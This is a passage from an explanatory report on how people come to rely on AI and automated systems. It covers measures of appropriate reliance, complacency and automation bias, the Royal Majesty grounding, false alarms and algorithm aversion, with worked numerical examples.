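The study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference, but it does not rule out fatigue. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's prompts and looked less carefully without them. That habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would still lead doctors to miss adenomas when they work without the software.

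People can remain watchful as they gain experience with an AI system. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

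Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so these users seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and intervening. That could be a sensible response to the agent's good record. It could also partly reflect a shift towards harder tasks, or who stays, since people who dislike the agent seldom reach 750 sessions. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

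### An upkeep procedure

To keep trust up to date, a unit should start with a log that records, for each decision, the type of case, the system's version, the person's judgement before seeing the advice, the advice and its stated confidence, the final decision, and the outcome once known. Without the person's first judgement, nobody can tell whether a correct decision came from the person or the system. Webb and Hunt would also log changes in the system's autonomy and review them after each mission, asking what would have happened if the team had acted differently. Staff should see regular summaries of the log for each type of case, since many people won't revise their trust after each result.

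The unit also needs test cases with known answers, which it keeps from the developer. It should re-test the system when there is a new version, a new group of patients, new equipment or a cluster of similar errors. For an update, it should run the old and new versions on the same cases and tell staff which types of error are new. A sudden change in how often people accept the system's advice is also worth investigating, though it may come from a change in their confidence in themselves.

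The test set has to be large enough to detect the changes that matter. Suppose a system has been right 90% of the time, and the unit raises the alarm if it gets at least 17 of 100 test cases wrong. An unchanged system would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time. The test would detect a fall in accuracy to 80% about four times in five, but a fall to 85% only about one time in three. Detecting smaller changes takes more cases or a lower threshold, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

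People need unaided practice to maintain their skills and to find out how good they still are. Radiologists who record a judgement before they see an AI program's output get this practice on every case, and their patients still benefit from the program. That doesn't work in a live colonoscopy, where the software highlights growths as the camera moves, so a centre could use recorded videos or reserve some days for work without AI. Reserved days give more realistic practice, but patients on those days don't get the software's help.

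The colonoscopy study doesn't show how much practice is enough, but it suggests that centres should pool their results, because reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 unaided examinations in each period, far more than one doctor performs in three months. Individual doctors could instead work through a fixed set of videos every few months, which would need fewer cases because every video has a known answer. Anyone who does markedly worse than before should practise more without the software, and the centre should not rely on them when the software fails.

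## Measuring whether people rely on the system when they should

A unit that logs its decisions still has to choose what to measure. The simplest measures are how much people say they trust the system and how often they follow its advice, but neither shows whether they follow it when they should.

### What questionnaires miss

In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying on the system less.

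Even a perfect correlation between how much people say they trust a system and how often they defer to it would not show whether they defer when they should. Suppose two doctors both rate their trust in a program at 8 out of 10, and each defers to it in half of the cases where she disagrees with it. One defers when the program is right and the other when it is wrong, yet their trust ratings and rates of agreement are the same. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can also express high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them.

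*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how little the rate of agreement reveals about the quality of decisions. A system gives advice on ten yes-or-no decisions and is right on seven, and a person follows it seven times. If she rejects the three wrong recommendations, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she rejects three of the right ones instead, only four are correct. Rejecting three at random would give an average of 5.8 correct decisions.

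### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior, and found 22. Ten used what they call the traditional view, in which people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the person and the system first gave different answers and one of them was right. Two used the dominance view, which measures whether the system's influence improved or worsened the decision.

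The same behaviour can get a different label under each view:

| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

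The experiments also differed in what they calculated. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported a rate of over-reliance, and only eight reported a rate of under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the system, which doesn't show whether they were right to agree.

Attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven of the experiments in the review, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Cognitive forcing and second opinions seemed to help, while difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system made reliance worse. Showing people the system's uncertainty or examples similar to the case made no clear difference.

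Some of this inconsistency may come from the measures. The review lists cognitive forcing as helpful based on the meal experiment, although overall accuracy in that experiment did not improve significantly. Another weakness is that 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, who may rely on a system differently from professionals.

### Two ratios and a worked example

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Participants answer a question, see the system's advice and then answer again. The researchers leave out cases where the advice matches the first answer, because nobody can tell whether a person who keeps that answer is relying on the system or on herself. They calculate two ratios from the rest, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out in full.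 In words, they are

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the system ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the system right,

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was first right and the system wrong.

Suppose a doctor and a program each judge 100 yes-or-no cases, and she then makes the final decision.

| Who was right at first | Cases | What the doctor did | Final decisions right |
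|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Kept her answer | 60 |
| Only the program | 20 | Switched in 14 | 14 |
| Only the doctor | 12 | Kept her answer in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 8 | Kept her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 |

Her relative AI reliance is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. The program improved her accuracy from 72% to 80%, but the program alone would also have been right 80% of the time. If she had sided with whichever of them was right each time they disagreed, she would have reached 92%.

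Researchers need to report both ratios because a change can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch correctly than explanations that only highlighted features of the case. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep a right answer than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether the examples did more good than harm.

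A single score can also rise without people getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If a system is usually right, people can improve their score by accepting more of its advice.

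### The same decisions with different denominators

Researchers can get very different rates from the doctor's 100 decisions, depending on what they divide by.

| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the program was wrong (over-reliance) or right (under-reliance) | 6 ÷ 12 = 50% | 6 ÷ 20 = 30% |
| All cases in which the program was wrong (over-reliance) or right (under-reliance) | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5% |
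| All disagreements | 6 ÷ 32 = 19% | 6 ÷ 32 = 19% |

The first row follows Schemmer and colleagues, the second is the traditional view, and the third uses the formulas in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review. A hospital would conclude from the second row that the doctor accepts far too much advice, but from the third that she errs equally in both directions.

The 70% is higher than the 50% because it includes the eight cases in which the doctor had already made the same mistake. The program confirmed those errors but did not cause them. If there were 36 such cases instead of eight, the rate would be 42 ÷ 48, or 87.5%, even though she handled every disagreement as before. A rate calculated this way therefore depends on how often the person and the system make the same mistakes, as well as on how the person responds to advice.

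Published rates are hard to compare for the same reason. The 48% acceptance rate for the forcing designs in the meal experiment is a share of all wrong suggestions, while the 26% for high-trust doctors in *Adjust for Trust* is a share of only the wrong diagnoses that contradicted the doctors' own. The trivia teams' much lower rates were calculated over a broader set of cases than Schemmer's ratios. We can't tell from these numbers which group relied on AI most sensibly.

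### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Trusting the program less could make the doctor less accurate, even though she gave way in half of the disagreements in which she was right. If she made only half as many switches, chosen at random from those she made before, she would make seven correct switches instead of 14 and three wrong ones instead of six. Her accuracy would fall from 80% to 76%.

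Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow a system from how well they choose when to follow it. They start with two reference points. The baseline is the accuracy of the better party alone, and the benchmark is the accuracy of an ideal judge who makes the best use of the case and both answers. They then calculate how well this ideal judge would do if she had to follow the system exactly as often as the real person did. This splits the person's shortfall into two parts:

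reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal judge at the person's rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline),

discrimination loss = (ideal judge at the person's rate − person's actual accuracy) ÷ (benchmark − baseline).

In the example, the baseline is 80% and the benchmark is 92%. The program was right in 20 of the 32 disagreements, and the doctor followed it in 20. An ideal judge who followed it that often would reach 92%, so the doctor's reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is (92 − 80) ÷ 12, or 100%, because she followed the program in some of the wrong cases. A colleague who always followed the program would also be right 80% of the time, but with a reliance loss of 100% and a discrimination loss of zero.

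The first doctor already follows the program often enough, so she needs to learn which kinds of case it gets wrong. The second has to start questioning it, but this will improve her decisions only if she can tell when to do so. Guo and colleagues accept that in practice, a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and suspected that explanations led them to accept too much of it. People followed the system more often than the ideal judge would, but this added little to their loss. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's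 prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely.

In the third experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even the ideal judge scored only slightly above the system alone. By calculating the benchmark before they run an experiment, researchers can avoid tasks where people could add almost nothing to the system's performance.

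The benchmark may be too high, though, because the doctor could reach 92% only if something in each case indicated whether the doctor or the program was right. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random ones, which do not. If the errors in the example are all random, the best policy is always to follow the program, and even a skilled doctor could not exceed 80%. To address this, Guo and colleagues also calculate a cautious estimate, which groups similar cases and checks the result on cases left out of the grouping. They report that their conclusions held.

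### Whether participants could have known better

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) object that many researchers blame participants for mistakes they could not have avoided. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has not made a bad decision just because the day stays dry. Researchers should therefore compare a person's choice with the best choice she could have made given the information she had, and not only with the outcome.

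Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI model with 80% accuracy predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants lose $0.50 whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. Suppose the model is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a predicted delay comes true 80% of the time, and participants should turn the flight down. If only one in ten is delayed, a predicted delay comes true just 31% of the time, and they should book. Participants aren't told how common delays are, so they can't work out whether to follow the prediction. Showing them the model's confidence doesn't solve this problem if they can't tell exactly which probability it represents.

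Researchers checked 46 published experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 had a right answer to judge people against, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to find the best decision, and three of those did so in only some conditions. Just seven of the 39 clearly judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. Someone paid a flat fee, for instance, cannot know whether the experimenters consider a missed error worse than a false alarm.

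The experiments still have some value. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not, and those who see them are more accurate, the explanations probably helped. But the researchers can't conclude that the other group was biased or relied on the system irrationally. The 46 experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and later ones may be better.

Hullman and colleagues argue that when participants use what they already know about flights, as doctors use what they know about patients, the experiment partly tests whether their beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They recommend recording each person's own prediction first and treating it as part of the evidence, as Guo and colleagues do.

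### The minimum record for an audit

The log that a unit keeps to update its trust already records each doctor's first answer, the program's advice, the final decision and the outcome once known. An auditor who wants to know whether the doctors rely on the program appropriately also needs:

- the correct answer for a sample of cases in which the doctor and the program agreed;
- what the doctor could see when she decided;
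- what the hospital had told her about the program's accuracy, how common the condition is and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

With the correct answers, the auditor can calculate every rate in the worked example and state its denominator. The other details help show whether the doctor could have known when to reject the advice.

Checking cases of agreement matters because nobody has an obvious reason to look at them again. If the auditor counted the eight shared mistakes in the example as correct, the program's measured accuracy would rise from 80% to 88%, and the measured over-reliance rate would fall from 70% to 50%. Schemmer's two ratios would not change because they leave out cases of agreement.

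In many workplaces, people see the case and the advice together, so there is no record of what they would have answered without the advice. Without that record, the auditor could see that the doctor accepted wrong advice in 14 cases, but not that she would have made the same mistake alone in eight of them. Asking doctors to answer before they see the advice in a random sample of cases would let the auditor estimate how often they would make the same mistake alone, without changing how the doctors work on the other cases.

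The auditor also needs enough disagreements for a precise estimate. The doctor's relative self-reliance of 50% comes from only 12 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 75%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side of the estimate would take about 96 such cases, or about 800 decisions at the same rate of disagreement.

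## Relying too much and relying too little

An audit can show that a doctor accepted a program's wrong advice in six of the twelve disagreements in which she had been right, but not why. She may have looked at the image and trusted the program over what she saw, or she may have barely looked. A doctor who rejects good advice may be tired of false alarms, or may dislike taking advice from a program at all. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for relying too much can make people rely too little.

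### Complacency and automation bias

Misuse takes two main forms. Complacency is failing to monitor a system that is usually right. Automation bias is accepting the system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the system.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies ideas from human factors research to language models that check software for security flaws. It describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman only because a program gave her a high score makes an error of commission. One who misses a cancer because a low score led them to skim the image makes an error of omission.

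Complacency can cause the same omission as automation bias, so telling them apart requires knowing what the person did before the mistake. A complacent radiologist has not looked for signs that the program is failing, while one with automation bias may have such signs in front of her and still go by its score.

### How a reliable system leads to a missed failure

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants had to detect failures in an automated system, either as their only task or alongside others. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. Among people doing several tasks, those with the constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability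 varied.

The result for people who did nothing except monitor suggests that complacency comes more from competing demands than from a fault of character. People with several tasks seem to move their attention away from whatever needs it least. A hospital whose staff miss a program's failures should therefore look at their workload before telling them to be more careful.

Moving attention in this way can be sensible. If checking a case takes one minute and a missed failure causes 100 minutes of extra work, checking every case pays only when the system fails more than once in 100 cases. Someone who checks less as the system improves is following this rule. The trouble is that the checking can fall as fast as the failures do, as in this example with invented figures for 10,000 cases:

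| | Failures | Share of cases checked | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| New system | 50 | 10% | 45 |

The new system fails a tenth as often, but nearly as many failures go unnoticed. The user also makes 8,000 fewer checks, which is worthwhile if each missed failure means only some extra work, but she may be checking far too little if one could cause a death.

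She also gets little evidence that she should check more, because at these rates she finds a failure about once in 2,000 cases. A long run without failures is weaker evidence that the system is reliable than it feels, since a system that fails once in 100 cases on average has about a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without a failure.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. An autopilot steered it along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. Less than an hour into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and takes no account of wind or current. From then on, wind and sea gradually pushed the ship to the west of its route. About 33 hours later it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, 17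 miles from where its officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. (The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, says that the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, which seems to count from departure.)

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains why nobody noticed that the receiver had changed mode. The receiver chirped for one second when it changed, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. But it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The officers read their position off its screen every hour to plot it on a chart, yet they all testified that they had not seen the letters.

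They seem to have relied on a different alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS had switched to dead reckoning, both figures came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The hourly plots did not provide an independent check either, because the officers took the coordinates from the GPS.

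The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from land-based radio stations and apparently worked throughout. The chief officer testified that he had compared its position with the GPS position at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the gap at 5 p.m. would have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the investigators thought the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed a second source.

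Up to this point the officers had been complacent. In the last few hours they showed automation bias, because they had evidence that the ship was in the wrong place but relied on the electronic map instead. The chief officer saw an object on the radar when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he saw no need to confirm it because the map showed the ship on course.

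According to the NTSB, the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never found the next buoy, but when the master asked, he said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that the radar might not have picked up the buoy. Lookouts told him of high red lights, which came from radio towers on Nantucket and are not generally visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged these reports but did not act on them.

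Misuse was only one cause of the accident. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance as part of the probable cause, along with the second officer's failure to act, but it also blamed poor training and poor design. The cruise line had bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The GPS receiver had marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read the mark. The autopilot's manual warned that operators with little to do might stop monitoring the system. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the owner's and designers' failings were closer to abuse, which then led to misuse.

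The NTSB found a similar pattern in a Northwest Airlines crash in Michigan in 1987. The crew apparently relied on a warning system to detect wrongly set flaps before take-off, instead of checking the flaps themselves. In both accidents, people treated a backup alarm as their main source of information. Accident reports can't show how often people do this without causing harm, because investigators see only the cases that end badly.

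### Wrong advice from AI systems

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

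| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

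The tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) included a condition without AI. The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. They read tutors' praise of students and judged whether it was effective, meaning that it connected the student's success to effort instead of giving a general "good job". In each condition they judged 20 responses, of which GPT-4 judged 16 correctly. The table gives the results for three of the five conditions.

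| | No AI | GPT-4's verdict | Verdict with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors' errors where GPT-4 was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Crowd workers' errors where GPT-4 was wrong | 53.6% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Tutors' errors where GPT-4 was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Crowd workers' errors where GPT-4 was right | 22.3% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Tutors' overall accuracy | 69.6% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
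| Crowd workers' overall accuracy | 71.4% | 74.2% | 74.8% |

Chen and colleagues count every error people made when GPT-4 was wrong as over-reliance. By that measure, the rate for crowd workers who saw only GPT-4's verdict would be 75.5%. But people without any AI got more than half of the same kind of case wrong, so the verdict added about 22 percentage points to the crowd workers' error rate and 14 to the tutors'.

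GPT-4's verdicts also prevented errors. Per 100 judgements, they led tutors to make about three more mistakes where GPT-4 was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. For crowd workers, the figures were about four more and seven fewer. If people responded the same way however accurate the verdicts were, GPT-4 would have to be right more than about 76% of the time to help the tutors and about 71% to help the crowd workers.

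Chen and colleagues conclude that novices rely too much on AI and experts too little. Their experts, who were tutors, rejected both wrong and right AI verdicts more often than the novices, who were crowd workers. But the tutors' average age was 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the crowd workers, so it is doubtful that they were experts at this task. Their training may have made them more confident in their own judgement without improving it. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict, since the AI was right 80% of the time.

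People also catch fewer errors when checking takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. The review also covers a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

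It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary medical work with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a language model, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign of it. In that trial, a classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not.

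The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That seems too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

### False alarms

Disuse attracts less attention than misuse. A grounded ship prompts an investigation, but when staff learn to ignore a warning system, nobody investigates until a warning they ignored turns out to have been correct. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

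Parasuraman and Riley blame many of the false alarms that lead to disuse on designers who ignore the base rate, which is how common the condition is. If the base rate is b, an alarm detects a share d of the real cases and also goes off in a share f of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are true = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a hospital monitors 10,000 cases, 100 of them real emergencies, and can set its alarm to be sensitive or strict. The share of alarms that staff act on is an assumption, chosen to show what may happen if they respond less often when most alarms are false.

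| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases detected | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless cases that set off the alarm | 5% | 1% |
| True alarms | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 16% | 45% |
| Share that staff act on (assumed) | 50% | 90% |
| Real cases caught | about 48 | 72 |

The hospital catches fewer emergencies with the sensitive alarm, even though the alarm detects more of them. The sensitive setting would do better only if staff acted on more than about 76% of its alarms. The calculation also assumes that staff choose which alarms to ignore at random. If they can tell from other signs that many alarms are false, the half they act on will include more than half of the real cases, and the sensitive setting will do better than calculated.

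The same alarm could work well where real cases are more common. If one case in ten were real instead of one in a hundred, the sensitive setting would give 950 true alarms and 450 false ones, so 68% of its alarms would be true. A manufacturer that tests its alarm on a group with many sick patients may therefore be surprised when staff on an ordinary ward ignore it.

Researchers call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* notes that the effect can undermine the person and the alarm as a team. It cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who found that the two together may do better than the person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

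Ignoring alarms isn't always a mistake, though. With the sensitive setting, staff have to respond about six times to catch one emergency. If each response took a nurse away from someone who needed her more, it could be right to ignore some alarms. Ignoring them is disuse only if catching one emergency is worth more than what staff could otherwise do in the time those six responses take.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

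People who ignore an alarm that is often false are reacting to its record, but people also reject algorithms that have a better record than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

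The results are compatible. The aversion appeared after people had watched an algorithm fail, while most of Logg's participants had seen no failures. Later work has looked for other differences. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and don't think the decision has to be tailored to an individual. Jackson Lu, a co-author, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI if either condition fails.

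The researchers tested this idea on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personalization. The results were consistent with the idea. For example, people tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. But the analysis used the coders' ratings in place of the participants' own views, and the tasks may have differed in other ways that mattered.

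In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, someone responding to the AI option would still be more positive than someone responding to the alternative about 44% of the time. The aversion varied with the type of product or service and with what the researchers called the AI. They argue that the resistance changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

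These reviews mostly explain what people prefer, and a preference can be right or wrong. A patient who wants a doctor to read her mammogram because her case feels unique may be mistaken if the program is more accurate for women like her, or right if the doctor has information about her that the program lacks. If perceived capability drives appreciation, a well-publicised improvement in AI could turn disuse into misuse without anyone checking whether the system is good at the task.

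People sometimes underuse a good system for reasons other than aversion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

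The physicians with the model evidently gained little from it. They may have distrusted its answers, or they may not have known how to ask for what they needed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* gives some support to the second explanation. It cites a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement, and other recent work suggesting that the benefit may be larger when physicians are also trained to use AI. If so, a hospital that tried to raise its doctors' trust in the model would not be addressing the cause of the problem.

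### Why a remedy for one failure can feed the other

Many remedies make people accept more or less of a system's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. GPT-4's written reasons had this effect in the tutoring experiment. They reduced errors where GPT-4 was right, increased them where it was wrong, and made no significant difference to overall accuracy. They also slowed people down, from about six or seven seconds per response when they saw only the verdict to ten to twelve when they also saw the reasons.

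*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) shows that aids for checking AI-generated answers can lead people to rely on the AI too much or too little. People checked answers with one of two aids or with only the source document. One aid was a language model's explanation, which also recommended a decision. The other, TopK, provided supporting information but no recommendation. Compared with people who had only the document, those with the explanation trusted and relied on the AI more and missed more of its errors. Those with TopK relied on it less and showed some tendency to reject correct answers. Both groups found their aid useful and easy to use, so asking users which aid they liked would not have revealed either problem.

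The stricter alarm can cause the same kind of trouble. Suppose that staff also search for emergencies themselves, and find half of those they haven't caught through the alarm. With the sensitive setting, they catch 48 through the alarm and 26 by searching, or 74 in total. With the strict setting, they catch 72 through the alarm and 14 by searching, or 86 in total. But if the strict alarm is so seldom wrong that they stop searching, they catch only 72, fewer than before the change. Staff would no longer be neglecting the alarm, but they would have become complacent about the 20 emergencies it misses.

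Warning people that a system makes mistakes can lead them to rely on it too little. If they can't tell which cases it gets wrong, they can respond only by rejecting more of its advice, whether right or wrong. The delays and other forcing designs in the meal experiment seem to have had this effect.

A remedy is more likely to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance if it makes the AI's answers easier to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, a highlighted patch of tissue that a radiologist can examine in two seconds is more likely to help than a written argument that takes her ten minutes to verify.

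The best remedy for the Royal Majesty would have been an autopilot that compared the GPS with an independent receiver and sounded an alarm when the two disagreed. In a letter after the accident, the NTSB (1997) said that the ship might not have run aground if it had had one. With this alarm, the officers could have kept trusting the GPS on the voyages when it worked. The comparison must use separate evidence, as the useless 200-metre alarm shows, and designers have to allow for normal differences. Near Bermuda, the two receivers' readings could differ by up to a mile even when both were working, so an alarm set at 200 metres would have gone off constantly and the officers would soon have ignored it.

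### Telling the failures apart

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, identify three errors that can lead people to rely too much or too little on a system. People may not recognise that they can choose between using the system and working by hand. They may misjudge how well each would do. Or they may know which is better and choose the other anyway, like a doctor who admits that the program is more accurate but wants to make the decision herself.

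Better information about accuracy should help people who misjudge it. It won't help a doctor who already knows the figures, and it will do little for someone who doesn't realise she can switch the system off. A manager can often find out which problem applies by asking people what options they thought they had and how accurate they believed each one was.

It also helps to record doubt, checking and reliance separately, as *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) does when it compares earlier experiments. Someone may doubt an answer but accept it without checking because she has no time. Someone else may check it, misread the source and accept it. Both count equally toward the acceptance rate, but the first person needs more time and the second needs a clearer source.

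The overall acceptance rate can't separate misuse from sensible use either, so a manager needs more specific signs:

| Failure | Signs in everyday records | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | People notice faults late or by accident, and seldom open the underlying data | Plant a known fault in busy and quiet periods, and time how long it takes someone to notice |
| Automation bias | People give up right first answers, or accept advice that evidence on their screen contradicts | Have people judge similar cases with and without the advice |
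| Response to false alarms | People respond more slowly or less often as false alarms build up, mostly to the kinds of alarm that are usually false | Make the alarm stricter on one ward and see whether the response recovers |
| Algorithm aversion | People reject right advice from the system more often than right advice from colleagues | Show the same advice labelled as a program's or a colleague's |

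The label test could help explain why doctors in the Swedish screening trial acted less often on the software's flags. If they responded differently to the same marks on the same images when only the label changed, aversion would be a likely cause. If they responded the same way, it would be more likely that the signs the software flagged were harder to see.

A unit may find both too much reliance and too little. Wrong verdicts misled the tutors, who also rejected right ones, so a manager who classed them as too trusting or too sceptical would have missed one of the two problems. Staff should know that the unit plants faults, and someone has to remove each one before it can harm a patient. If the unit plants them too often, people start watching for them and look more vigilant in the test than they are on an ordinary day.

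## When trust is imposed or exploited

The people who bought or designed a system may have caused a problem themselves, because they can force others to rely on the system or make it seem more reliable than it is. A manager who plants faults or swaps labels is looking for the cause in the staff instead.

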